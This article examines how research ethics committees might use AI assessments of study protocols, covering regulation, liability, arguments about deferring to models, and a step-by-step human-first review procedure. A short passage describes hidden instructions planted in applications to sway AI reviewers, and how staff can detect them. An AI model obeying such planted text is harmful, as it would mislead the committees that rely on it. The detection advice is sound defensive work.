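The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems used for purposes the Act lists, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits, law enforcement and the courts. Ethics review of research isn't on that list, so a tool that only assesses protocols is probably not high-risk. A tool that also evaluated investigators' performance at work could be high-risk under the Act's employment category.

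If the Act doesn't classify a tool as high-risk, the developer is exempt from duties such as setting up a risk management system and designing the tool for human oversight. The classification is a poor guide to the harm a bad assessment could do. A model that misses a dangerous drug interaction could contribute to a serious injury, yet its developer has lighter duties under the Act than the developer of software that ranks job applicants.

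### What official bodies have published on committees' own use of AI

Most official guidance is about the use of AI in studies rather than by review committees. For the October 2022 recommendations, HHS asked SACHRP, its advisory committee, ten questions, including when people in a dataset count as human subjects and which studies are exempt. None was about review committees using AI in their own work. SACHRP's earlier *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also dealt with AI in research, and SACHRP's members couldn't agree on a concise background description of the technology.

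US committees should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and SACHRP thought most committees would take this to exclude harms to groups, such as the reinforcement of existing bias. A general-purpose model might flag such a harm, and its concern could be ethically sound but a poor legal basis for rejecting the study. A committee should therefore check whether each concern in an AI-written assessment falls within its powers before including it in a decision letter.

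SACHRP, at least in its old form, won't update this advice, because HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, OHRP also fell to about ten staff in spring 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength, and its director lost the job after only a few months. The group says OHRP had long lacked the resources to inspect many committees or issue much formal guidance.

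OHRP does not appear to have published guidance on committees' own use of AI, but the ordinary rules on membership, review and approval still apply when committees use it. Older guidance, such as OHRP's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), remains relevant to who may decide.

Other US agencies have addressed AI in related kinds of review. Harvard Catalyst's *Federal Guidance*, an index for researchers, has an entry on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introducing AI into its reviews. The entry raises questions about keeping data confidential and human judgement central. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has restricted the use of AI to review grant applications. A committee could borrow ideas from both agencies, but neither FDA review nor grant review replaces ethics review.

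Accreditors and foreign regulators can add their own requirements, but AAHRPP's webinar, the HRA's plan and the NHMRC's questions include none for committees' own use of AI. Canadian and Australian membership rules, like the US ones, are written for human reviewers, so a model trained on ethics textbooks or case law couldn't serve as the ethics or legal member. Canada's national policy on research ethics requires a committee to have at least five members, including one who is knowledgeable in ethics. Australia's National Statement requires at least eight, including a lawyer.

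The European Commission's living guidelines are more explicit about research funding. They hold funders fully responsible for their use of generative AI and advise that it should have no role in evaluating the scientific content of projects, though funders may use it to improve other internal processes. Funders should also prohibit hidden instructions to AI tools in proposals and protect their IT systems against them. The guidelines don't bind ethics committees, but a committee would have difficulty explaining why its decisions on participants' safety need less human control than decisions on research money.

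The Commission also distinguishes several forms of human oversight. In one, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. In another, people help design the system and monitor how it operates. An institution that promises "human oversight" without specifying which form could mean that a member assesses every study, or only that a manager looks at the tool's monthly statistics. Looking only at the statistics wouldn't satisfy the US requirements for expedited or full review.

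### What a disclaimer can and can't change

A disclaimer such as "this assessment does not replace committee review" usually describes the law correctly, but it doesn't create the committee's responsibility, which would be the same even if the vendor had promised that the tool was perfect. The disclaimer also doesn't prove that any review took place, and a regulator investigating a bad approval would look at what the members did.

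The division of liability between the vendor and the institution depends more on their contract than on the warning on the screen. A vendor may cap the damages it will pay or exclude some losses. It may also ask the institution for an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's costs if someone else sues. A large university can try to negotiate these terms and seek an indemnity from the vendor instead. A researcher who accepts a chatbot's standard terms usually has no chance to negotiate.

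Participants are not parties to the vendor's contract, so its limits on liability don't normally bind them. Some laws also restrict what a disclaimer can exclude. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and prevents suppliers from contracting out of their liability under it. An injured participant would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor could reply that the committee made the decision and should have noticed the problem.

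Institutions can't pass the risk to participants through the consent form either. The Common Rule prohibits wording that makes participants waive their legal rights or appear to do so, or that releases the investigator, sponsor, institution or its agents from liability for negligence. A form could tell participants that the committee used AI, but it couldn't ask them to accept the consequences of a negligent review.

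A university that offers its own tool to applicants may be responsible for the tool's advice. In the closest well-known case, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$650 in damages after the airline's website chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the airline's arguments that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site and that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer.

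The decision doesn't bind other courts, and an airline's relationship with a customer differs from a university's relationship with a researcher. A clear warning that only the ethics office can confirm an exemption would also help the university, because it would make it less reasonable for applicants to rely on the tool. But the case shows the risk of publishing a tool under an institution's name and then denying responsibility for its answers. The university's position would be even weaker if its staff had told applicants to follow the tool's advice.

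A vendor's warning can increase the committee's legal risk. Suppose the vendor states that its tool often misses dangers to children, and the committee approves a study of children after reading little except the tool's report. A lawyer for a child injured in the study could cite the warning as evidence that the committee knew about the weakness. Whether the child could sue the institution, the committee, or individual members depends on state or national law. The Common Rule leaves in place state and local laws that give participants additional protection.

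Investigators have their own responsibilities, whatever the tool or committee concludes. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court considered claims by families whose children had taken part in a study of lead paint in rented homes. An ethics committee had approved the study, but the court held that researchers could still owe participants a legal duty of care and sent the cases back for further proceedings. An investigator who relied on a favourable AI-written assessment would presumably have an even weaker defence than one who relied on a committee's approval.

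The EU Clinical Trials Regulation likewise does not change national or EU law on the civil and criminal liability of sponsors and investigators. It also requires member states to have a system for compensating participants harmed in a trial on their territory. Such a system may pay an injured participant before anyone has worked out whether the mistake came from the investigator, the committee or the software.

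The table separates what each party remains responsible for from what a disclaimer or contract might change.

| Party | What it remains responsible for | What a disclaimer or contract might change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Duties under its contract, and under product or negligence law where these apply | How much it owes the institution, within legal limits |
| Institution | Compliance with research rules, and its choice of tools and staff | Whether it can recover losses from the vendor |
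| Committee | Its determinations | Evidence of what members knew about the tool's weaknesses |
| Investigator | The accuracy of the application and the conduct of the study | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool's advice |

A specific limitations statement can affect disputes over responsibility more than a general disclaimer can. If a vendor discloses that its tool never received the consent form, the committee will find it hard to argue that it was misled about consent. If the vendor knew of the gap but displayed only "AI can make mistakes", the institution has a stronger complaint against the vendor. The committee would still be responsible for reviewing consent in both cases.

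## Is it wrong to let an AI system make the ethical judgement?

Many objections to letting an AI system decide on a study would lose their force if its judgements became as good as a committee's. The strongest remaining objection would be that somebody must answer to participants for the risks they take. This is a good reason to leave the decision with people. It doesn't rule out AI advice, but it does count against committees that sign off on whatever a model recommends. The objection is harder to apply where no competent committee exists.

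To test the objections, suppose that a future model assessed 1,000 real protocols. Suppose also that independent experts, who didn't know who had written each assessment, found that the model missed no more serious problems and raised no more false alarms than good committees did. No current tool is known to have passed such a test. The result would show that informed people found no more to object to in the model's judgements than in a committee's, but it wouldn't prove the model right about hard cases, where experts disagree.

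Few people in this debate want to remove ethics committees. Grohmann, who opposes automating their work, knows of no proposal to automate ethics review completely. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, whose design she criticises, would also leave final decisions to people. Much of the dispute is about deference, which means adopting an adviser's judgement because of their expertise, without being convinced by their reasons. A committee that defers to a model still makes the formal decision, but it adopts the model's ethical judgement instead of forming its own.

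### Who answers to the participants?

Brian Earp, another author of the Chat-IRB proposal, asked in an article by Kusterbeck who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important. The law usually points to the committee and its institution. The moral argument for keeping the decision with people goes further:

1. Whoever permits a study that could harm participants should be answerable to them for that decision.
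2. Being answerable means giving one's reasons, accepting blame for a bad decision and helping to put it right.
3. An AI system can write out reasons, but it can't accept blame or make amends.
4. Therefore, an AI system should not be the one that permits the study.

In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah said that trust is a relationship between two agents who can hold each other responsible, so for now committees should ask why they should rely on AI rather than why they should trust it.

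One objection is that an institution could answer for the model. A university could adopt a policy of following the model's judgements, much as a hospital relies on an automatic blood analyser. It could provide some accountability by publishing test results, compensating injured participants and dropping a model that performed badly. But suppose a drug trial injures a woman with a heart condition, and she asks why anyone thought the risk was acceptable for people like her. A committee member who weighed that risk could explain their reasons, and the woman could dispute them. A university official could only reply that the model is usually right and pass on reasons that perhaps nobody at the university had considered.

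Committees often fall short of this ideal. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that many give researchers too little explanation and keep inadequate records of their reviews. In his interview, Seah asked how often anyone has traced harm to a participant to something a committee did or failed to do. If this almost never happens, committee members are answerable mainly in theory, and participants would lose less from a switch to a model than the argument suggests. However, committees can start explaining their decisions to participants, whereas a more accurate model would still not be answerable.

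### The moral crumple zone

An institution doesn't necessarily solve the problem by having a person sign the model's recommendation. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a paper on accidents involving automated systems, describes how the person closest to a system can take the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

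One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscures how automation had shaped their situation, partly by giving them less practice flying by hand.

Suppose a committee chair has three hours to sign off 30 expedited studies, or six minutes each. Each study has a favourable AI-written assessment, but nobody has told her which dangers the model tends to miss. One of the studies later injures a participant, and the records show that she approved it.

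She deserves blame only to the extent that she could have discovered the danger and was free to refuse. In this case, most of the blame belongs to the people who chose the tool and set her workload. She still deserves some, because by signing she told everyone that she had reviewed the study, when she knew she hadn't done so properly. A member who had two free days and the full protocol but read only the model's summary would deserve much more.

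Adding a signature therefore doesn't make the decision answerable to participants. The chair can't explain the judgement any better than the university official could, and the institution now has someone to blame. Members need expertise as well as time to evaluate a model's output, so Seah wants institutions to work out what that expertise is before the model's use becomes routine.

### Does a committee's authority depend on its members?

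Another argument for having humans decide is legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others should accept. A committee gives permission on behalf of a wider community, including people who may take part in the study. Its authority comes partly from including lay people and others from outside the research profession. A model doesn't belong to that community, so its permission would lack this authority even if its judgement were right.

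If a model made the ethical determinations, the private company that chose its values would have a say in which research could take place, and participants might have none. Grohmann picked Claude for EthicAlly because its maker, Anthropic, trains it on a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. Sources for the version she describes include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Grohmann warns that commercial priorities could make a model too cautious about legitimate research on violence, sexuality or political extremism, although EthicAlly did not refuse to assess any of the sensitive proposals in her tests.

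The legitimacy argument is weaker if committees don't represent participants either. Institutions usually appoint the members, clinicians are the majority on many committees, and a single lay member can't speak for everyone a study might affect. A model's authority also needn't come from membership. If a parliament decided, after proper public consultation, that a model could approve low-risk surveys, the model's approvals would have some democratic backing.

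Porsdam Mann and colleagues believe that society expects only people to make ethical decisions, and that participants could see a committee's use of AI as a "disingenuous abrogation of duty". This is a prediction about trust, and attitudes could change as people get used to the tools. Even if everyone trusted a model, that wouldn't by itself show that it had a right to decide.

### Does ethical judgement need understanding?

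A more philosophical argument is about what a model can grasp:

1. To judge a study well, one must understand why its risks matter to the people involved.
2. Language models have no such understanding.
3. Therefore, language models can't judge a study well.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe weighing moral considerations as a "quintessentially human" task and acknowledge that delegating even part of it may look like an abdication of moral responsibility. They reply that people would still make the difficult judgements, and that a model trained on a committee's record would learn from past examples of human empathy and judgement.

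Leaving the difficult judgements to people answers the objection that using an AI system abdicates responsibility, if those people really make the judgements. The argument about learning from examples is less convincing. A decision letter may record that a compassionate reviewer asked for a counsellor to be available, but not why she thought of it. A model trained on such letters could learn to request counsellors without learning when participants need something else.

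Hey and colleagues call it a category mistake to attribute moral values to a language model, because it has no goals of its own and its output depends heavily on what people ask. They consider it morally dangerous to outsource ethical analysis to models, and fear that people who think of models as having values will gradually start doing so. Grohmann leaves open whether models reason in the human sense. She thinks the appearance of sophisticated reasoning may be enough for a support tool, and she questions the assumption that all human reviewers show empathy.

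If the model in the thought experiment spots as many dangers as a good committee, its lack of understanding doesn't make participants less safe, just as a smoke alarm can warn people without understanding fire. Understanding probably matters more for studies unlike any the model has encountered, such as a country's first trial that deliberately infects volunteers. Testing the model on 1,000 ordinary protocols would provide little evidence of how well it would assess such a trial.

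Understanding also matters for a committee that defers to an AI system. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. Someone can know it because a reliable adviser told her, yet be unable to explain it or to judge a slightly different case. A committee that relied on a model in this way could correctly reject a dangerous study but be unable to tell the researcher whether a lower dose would be acceptable. This is again a problem of answerability, and making the model more accurate would not solve it.

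### Learning from past mistakes

Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that a model trained on past decisions may inherit their blind spots, such as overlooking the ethical significance of groups that rarely appeared in past reviews. Such blind spots can be serious. In 1969 a US government panel, made up mostly of doctors, reviewed the Tuskegee study and recommended that it continue. A model trained on the decisions of panels like that one would probably have made the same recommendation. The study ended only after Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee who had been objecting since 1966, took the story to the press.

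The bias in past decisions came from people, and Seah argued in his interview that it is easier to correct in AI. Telling reviewers that they are biased may not change how they judge, but developers can monitor a model's output, retrain it and test it again. He suggested that committees audit their old decisions and flag the biased ones for both the model and its users. He also said committees should be free to depart from past decisions when they have good reasons, as judges are.

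An audited model could be fairer than the committee it learned from. But someone must first recognise which of the committee's past decisions were wrong, and even the experts in the thought experiment might share the model's blind spots.

Widespread use of a single model would make shared blind spots harder to notice. If 50 committees independently judge similar studies of prisoners, a few may object to a practice that the others accept, and their objections may start a debate. If all 50 defer to the same model, the practice could pass everywhere without anyone questioning it.

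### Objections to deciding and objections to advising

These arguments count more heavily against a model that decides than against one that advises:

| Objection | If the model decides | If the model advises |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer to participants | Strong, however accurate the model is | Weak, if members can explain and defend their own decision |
| The model has no place in the community | Moderate, since public authorisation could partly meet it | Weak, since committees already consult outsiders |
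| The model lacks understanding | Strongest for unfamiliar studies | Weaker, if members understand the issue themselves |
| Training data contain past blind spots | Strong until independent people have checked the results | Still serious, because advice can spread the same blind spots |

Several writers accept AI advice on these grounds. The philosopher Philip Nickel argues in *The Prospect of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Ethics Review* (2024) that AI can support committees, for example by highlighting relevant passages and suggesting precedents, if they engage with it appropriately. He thinks committees would be wiser to take an active part in developing such tools. Hey and colleagues want researchers to use models while still shaping a study, and insist that the investigator remains responsible for thinking through its ethics.

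Others want clearer limits before committees use AI. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* asks how much of the review, if any, committees should delegate to it. The paper also asks whether researchers can rely on AI to write the sections of an application on risks and ethical justification, for which it considers expert judgement essential. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb list accountability and the loss of professional skills among the concerns AI raises in research and healthcare.

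Grohmann suspects that some ethics professionals see even supportive tools as a slippery slope. The concern is reasonable, because a committee can go from considering a tool's advice to deferring to it without changing any rule. In Seah's view, a committee is using "AI for moral deliberation" as soon as a model informs its members' ethical analysis.

### The case for deferring to a model

Seah is willing to go further than most. Seah (2025), in *Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an abstract for a conference talk that he labels work in progress, argues that committees without moral expertise should consider deferring to a well-built and suitably trained model. His slides, *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, present the argument roughly as follows:

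1. Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
2. This requires moral expertise, meaning the knowledge and skills to identify and weigh competing moral considerations.
3. Committees currently lack this expertise.
4. There are good reasons to believe that some AI systems will have more of it than most committees.
5. Therefore, committees should use such systems to assist them in making appropriate ethical judgements.

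The conclusion in the slides is about assistance, while the abstract is about deference, and the premises support assistance much better. A committee with no statistician should get statistical advice, but that doesn't mean the committee should adopt every recommendation without understanding it.

The claim that AI will have more expertise also needs better evidence. Seah argues that a model with a comprehensive ethics library and the ability to reason would match a human expert's knowledge and skills. He mentions models that imitate particular thinkers, such as PeterSinger.AI. But a model can reproduce a philosopher's arguments and still miss a fact in a protocol that should worry a reviewer. Ferrario, a bioethics researcher in Zurich, discusses a test in which GPT-4 could identify and explain complex issues in medical ethics but had room to improve at capturing the depth of real dilemmas.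 Newer models may do better.

Training in philosophy does not guarantee a single answer either. Both ethicists in the study by Hey and colleagues had doctorates in philosophy, yet they mostly raised different issues.

Seah agrees that committees should recruit ethicists, and presents deferring to AI as a stopgap until they do. To the objection that AI makes mistakes, he replies that people do too, especially when tired or under pressure. A harder problem, which he raises himself, is that members without expertise may be unable to question a model's ethical judgement. The committees with the most to gain from deferring are therefore the least able to tell when they shouldn't. Someone else would have to validate the model for them, and Seah says that tools for ethics review should meet standards like those for clinical AI.

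A stronger case for delegation is that poor or slow review can do harm. A missed danger can injure a participant, and a needless delay can keep patients waiting for a useful treatment. Simon Kolstoe, who co-wrote the study of inconsistency among English committees, argues in The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* that people should explore and use any tool that helps them make better ethical decisions.

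This argument is hardest to answer if the model is better than the committee. Suppose that, out of 100 serious problems, a committee working alone misses ten and a model misses five. A committee that reads the model's advice misses seven, because it dismisses two valid warnings. Keeping the decision with the committee then leaves two more problems in place than letting the model decide. A participant injured by one of them could reasonably ask what she had gained from having a person make the mistake.

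These figures are invented, but experiments in medicine show that people do sometimes reject correct advice. Anyone who defends leaving the decision to humans has to accept that it could make some participants less safe. That may be acceptable if the added risk is small and members actually explain and defend their decisions. If they only sign what the model writes, participants don't benefit from human judgement, and nobody can answer to them for the decision.

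### Places without a competent committee

The choice looks different where the alternative to AI review is no review. *Global surgery research* notes that ethics committees are not available everywhere in low- and middle-income countries. Abdissa, Abay and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 and ethics in action*, report that African committees face inadequate institutional support, low member engagement and limited review capacity.

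Seah is the first author of *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), a response to Moodley, Malpani and Reis. Their concerns included a lack of resources, the review of research conducted in LMICs, and automation bias. The response argues that these concerns are not entirely unique to poorer countries, but accepts that committees there would probably face greater hurdles in building a system suited to local conditions. It also claims that they could gain a great deal:

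- Building a system would encourage investment in open-access research-ethics literature about LMICs, which could also serve as training data.
- Committees would have a training and review tool that was always available, even if foreign funding for ethics education ended.
- A committee short of people could provide a "minimal acceptable standard" of review, especially in urgent cases.
- A national system could help detect ethics dumping, in which researchers move a study to a country with weaker protections because they couldn't get it approved at home. It could also detect IRB shopping, in which they look for the committee most likely to approve it.

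An assessment that finds half the dangers in a study is better than nothing if the study would go ahead anyway. But if the lack of an ethics committee currently keeps a risky foreign trial out of a country, a cheap AI approval could let it in. The sponsor could then claim the study had passed local review, which would make ethics dumping easier.

Relying on AI assessments could also be unjust to people in poor countries. If they have only software to assess their risks while people in rich countries have a committee, the stopgap could become a permanent, inferior service, and governments might use it as an excuse not to fund committees. But it would be wrong to withhold a useful tool from today's participants because their country should have had a better committee. The tool is easiest to justify when it helps local reviewers question or refuse a study, and hardest to justify when a sponsor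 can use it to bypass those reviewers.

Some African ethics committees already have AI tools meant to support their reviewers. According to the *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium*, Mozambique's national committee uses AI only for administrative screening, and human review is essential because AI can't fully capture cultural, linguistic and ethical context. But the screening also identifies ethical risks, so even this limited use involves some ethical advice.

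More than 30 committees in ten African countries use RHInnO Ethics, an online review system. *Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* (Kombe, 2025) describes the AI model that Kombe's team has added to it. The model condenses trial documents, sometimes more than 1,000 pages long, into 20-page summaries, identifies key issues and suggests decisions. Reviewers can accept, change or reject the suggestions, and the developers use the changes to improve the model.

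Kombe began this work after waiting nine months for ethics approval of his master's research and receiving only one comment. He says a complex protocol might once have taken three years to gain approval, and that the online system alone reduced this to between six months and a year. He estimates that AI could cut that to one to four weeks, and iAfrica quotes him as saying it already has. By his figures, the online system saved at least two years, while the AI could save less than one more year. Much of the delay therefore came from how committees handled applications, and they can improve that without delegating any ethical judgement.

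Neither account reports whether reviewers who use the AI find as many problems as before. Kombe emphasises that reviewers always have the final say. But a reviewer who reads 20 pages out of 1,000 can judge only what the model included, and she could still take the blame for a danger on one of the other 980.

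## How can a committee use an assessment and still make its own decision?

A committee is most likely to reach its own decision if its members read the protocol and write down their concerns before they open the AI-written assessment. They can then compare their concerns with the assessment, discuss the differences and give reasons in their own words. Most parts of this procedure come from published proposals or research funders' rules. No ethics committee appears to have tested the whole procedure. It will probably take longer than a review without AI when a study goes to a full meeting.

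In an invented example, a public health team wants to interview 60 workers at a meat-packing plant about injuries they never reported to their employer. The plant is the only one in its town, and many of the workers are migrants. Each interview would last 90 minutes and take place in the break room during a shift, and each worker would get $40. The ethics office sends the study to full review because workers could lose their jobs if their answers leaked.

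| Step | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a permitted tool, under agreed data terms | Contract work, or staff and computers to run a model locally | Some funders require it, but nobody has tested how well it prevents leaks |
| Write notes before opening the assessment | A full reading of the protocol | Tested in other fields, with mixed results |
| Compare the notes with the assessment | Reviewers' time | Only proposed |
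| Discuss members' own concerns first | Meeting time | Only proposed, though experiments on group discussion support it |
| Give reasons in the committee's own words | Drafting time | Only proposed as a safeguard against deference |
| Record which AI points the committee accepted or rejected | Staff time, and a file that outsiders may ask to see | Only proposed |
| Tell the researcher | Possible loss of trust | Only proposed, though experiments elsewhere have measured the loss of trust |

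### Before anyone uploads the protocol

An application often contains details that the published study will leave out. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* gives as examples where participants live and the name of their institution or tribal community. In the plant study, deleting workers' names wouldn't be enough, because "the town's only meat-packing plant" identifies the employer, and the date and type of an injury could identify a worker. Staff could remove the town's name and the details of past injuries before uploading the protocol. But they should keep the fact that the town has no similar employer, because it makes losing a job there more serious.

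The contract with the vendor should state who can read the text and how long the vendor keeps it, and should forbid training on it. Some funders make individual reviewers responsible for these protections. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* require grant reviewers to set their AI tools so that the data are neither stored permanently nor used for training. Reviewers must also disclose their use of AI when they submit a recommendation.

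Other funders prohibit or restrict reviewers' use of AI, whatever the tool's settings. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the development and review* prohibits reviewers of funding applications from using generative AI, including tools that an institution has bought and deployed. In the United States, according to Harvard Medical School's *Harvard Guidance on Use of AI in Research*, NIH reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The National Science Foundation bars its reviewers from uploading proposals to tools it hasn't approved.

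The NHMRC, Australia's main health research funder, has become more open to AI. In June 2023 it warned that reviewers who entered confidential application text into generative AI would breach their duties (NHMRC 2023). Its *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) accepts that such tools can help reviewers with practical tasks like drafting and summarising, but it includes safeguards for confidentiality and still requires experts to make the judgements.

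None of these rules covers ethics committees, so each committee has to choose for itself. Running a model on the institution's own servers gives it the most control over the data, but *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* notes that this requires technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which could use up the savings. In its discussion of animal research, it also warns that a university's internal system can still expose data through stored copies and logs.

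A committee should bar AI for a particular study if the researchers have promised a community that only the team and the committee will see certain information. It should also bar a tool whose vendor has a stake in the result. Lack of time may be the most common reason for a ban, because if nobody on the committee can read the protocol properly, the assessment will in effect replace the committee's own review.

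*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* warns that a model's feedback may be too favourable if the researchers used a model from the same company to write their application. The committee could use another company's model, although the two models may share some blind spots.

Staff should also look for hidden instructions in the application. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* argues that committees using AI to screen protocols need a policy on this now. Staff could extract all the text from each file and compare it with what a person sees on the page. If they find an instruction to an AI reviewer, they should ask the researchers about it and review the study without the tool.

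### Members' notes come first

Many committees already have a structure that can support independent notes. At Brigham Young University, each study has a first and a second reviewer, and all members are expected to read every study, according to the university's *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance*. Such a committee could have both reviewers send their notes to the office before staff release the AI-written assessment.

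*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* recommends using AI only after people have completed their review, to check the decision for consistency and look for overlooked issues. This would best protect members' judgement, but a committee that has already voted may not want to reopen a study over one new point. Releasing the assessment after reviewers have written their notes but before the meeting is a reasonable compromise.

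Deciding before seeing AI advice has had mixed results in other fields. If reviewers write their notes first, the tool can't save them any reading time. A member in a hurry might also write "no issues" just to see the assessment. To make that harder, the form could ask for the worst thing that could happen to a participant and the page of the protocol that deals with it.

The first reviewer of the plant study, a nurse, writes that supervisors will see who enters the break room. The second reviewer, who used to work on a production line, writes that workers can't leave the line without a supervisor's permission, so moving the interviews to another room wouldn't keep participation secret.

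### Comparing, discussing and keeping a record

The reviewers then open the assessment and mark which points are new. They check each new point against the protocol, and staff check any rules it cites. San Diego State University's guidance for researchers, *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, warns that generative AI may answer from another institution's policies. An assessment could likewise cite a genuine rule that doesn't apply.

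At the meeting, the chair starts with concerns that the tool didn't raise, because groups tend to neglect what only one member knows. The committee then discusses the tool's points. "The tool flagged it" isn't a reason to require a change, and "the tool didn't flag it" isn't a reason to drop a concern. The completed record might look like this:

| Concern | Who raised it | What the committee decided |
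|---|---|---|
| Supervisors will see who enters the break room | The nurse and the tool | Accepted. Interviews must take place away from the plant. |
| Workers need permission to leave the line | The former production worker | Accepted. Interviews must take place outside working hours. |
| A lawyer could demand the recordings in an injury claim | The tool | Accepted after checking the protocol. Researchers must delete recordings once they have transcripts without names. |
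| The $40 payment may put pressure on workers | The tool | Rejected. The sum is modest for a 90-minute interview. |
| The study needs a permit from the workplace safety regulator | The tool | Rejected. Staff found no such rule. |
| An interpreter might be a co-worker | Another member, during the discussion | Accepted. Interpreters must come from outside the plant. |

The interpreter problem appeared in neither the reviewers' notes nor the assessment, so a committee that only voted on a merged list of points from both would have missed it.

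Discussing six points for two minutes each would take 12 of the 40 minutes that an English committee has for a study. Staff could save some of that time by dealing with spelling mistakes and missing signatures before the meeting.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose audits that record how often reviewers depart from a model's recommendations, in what situations, and why. The record described above would supply that information if the office also kept the original assessment, the reviewers' first notes, and the model and prompt versions. But a lawyer or auditor might later ask for the file, so members may become reluctant to disagree with the tool on record, as the radiologists in the x-ray experiment seemed to be. Recording the committee's reasons without naming individual members could help.

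Members could be accepting most of the tool's points out of deference rather than because the points are good. To check, the office could withhold the assessment for a random tenth of studies until after the decision. If members rarely raised the tool's points in those studies but accepted nearly all of them in the others, the office would know that the tool was changing decisions. It would still need independent experts to judge whether those changes were improvements.

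### Reasons, notice and appeals

The decision letter should give the committee's own reasons. A sentence copied from an assessment, such as "the recruitment approach raises potential confidentiality concerns", tells the researchers little about what to change. The committee could instead write, "Supervisors would know who took part if interviews happened during shifts. Please hold them outside working hours and away from the plant." A member who can explain the problem this way can also defend the request if the researchers disagree.

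Software can still help with the wording. Northeastern University's review office already uses AI daily to draft feedback, though its advice to researchers begins with "Think first." Under a workable rule, a member would supply the requirement and the reason, and software would edit only the language. Editing can still change the meaning, for instance by turning "must" into "should consider", so the member has to read the final letter.

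The letter should also tell the researchers how the committee used AI. In the plant study it could include: "Two members reviewed your protocol before the committee read an AI-written assessment. The assessment prompted change 3, on deleting recordings. The committee checked that point and takes responsibility for all four changes." This shows the researchers where an AI error could have affected them.

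Fairness is another reason for notice, since a committee that asks researchers to disclose their use of AI should be willing to disclose its own. Kusterbeck reports that Thomas Harter's committee recently added questions to its application form about whether AI helped to write the protocol. The University of Queensland's *Guide for responsible AI use in developing human research ethics applications* (2026) tells researchers to document and acknowledge their use of AI.

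Researchers also need to be told about the use of AI before they submit, so that they can object to the upload of confidential material. This notice may lead some to trust the committee less and others to write their applications to suit the tool. It also doesn't improve the review itself. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* notes that AI used only to sort applications could still affect reviewers' views, even if everyone knows about it.

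A researcher who believes that a required change rests on an AI error should be able to see the relevant passage and ask for a review. Ideally, members who haven't read the assessment would do the review, though a small committee may have few of them. Running the tool again would be a poor way to settle the dispute, because the same model may repeat its mistake. In the United States, the institution's officials can't approve a study that the committee has rejected, so a committee has to make the final decision on the appeal.

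Appeals mostly correct false alarms, because researchers have no reason to appeal against an approval. An appeal will therefore almost never expose a danger that both the tool and the committee missed. Participants are more likely to discover such a danger, so when one complains, the office should check the assessment and the members' notes.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want committees to be open with the public about using AI and to consider consulting people before and after introducing a model. A public page that describes the tool, its test results and the committee's procedure would probably serve participants better than a line in the consent form, because consent forms are already long and the line could make participants think that a machine had approved the study. The consent process should mention AI if the committee will upload information about identifiable participants. For example,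 if the plant's workers helped to design the study, the researchers should ask them before their accounts of past injuries go to a vendor.

### When only one person reviews the study

Most studies never reach a committee meeting. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% expedited and 3% full board, according to the university's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). With that mix, a safeguard that depends on committee discussion would cover only 15 of 500 protocols.

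For expedited studies, *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* suggests that a person should first decide that expedited review is enough. A model could then check that the application contains everything needed to support that decision. The same order would work for exemptions. A staff member would write down the exemption category and the reason, then look at the tool's answer, and pass the study to a colleague if the two differed. This adds little work when they agree, but agreement doesn't prove them right, because both may have relied on the word "anonymous" in the protocol.

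A committee's rules for its own use of AI should also cover amendments and renewals of approved studies. UCCS approved 206 requests for changes in the same year, slightly more than its 195 new applications. An assessment of the original plant study would be out of date if the researchers later decided to photograph injuries. The William Osler Health System's *Guidelines Use of Generative AI in Submissions to Osler REB* applies the hospital's disclosure rules to amendments and renewals as well as new applications.

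### An illustrative year of 500 protocols

A university could realistically have 500 protocols to review in a year. Vanderbilt University's *One year in, Vanderbilt's SBER IRB evolves with researcher feedback* (2026) reports that a new committee for social, behavioural and educational research, with 17 researchers as members, has processed 405 studies.

Suppose 40 of the 500 protocols have a serious flaw. An AI tool flags 36 of them and 92 of the 460 sound protocols. In total, it flags 128 protocols and leaves 372 unflagged, including four with a serious flaw. Members who read a protocol without AI notice 70% of serious flaws.

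| How the committee works | Calculation | Flawed studies that pass |
|---|---|---|
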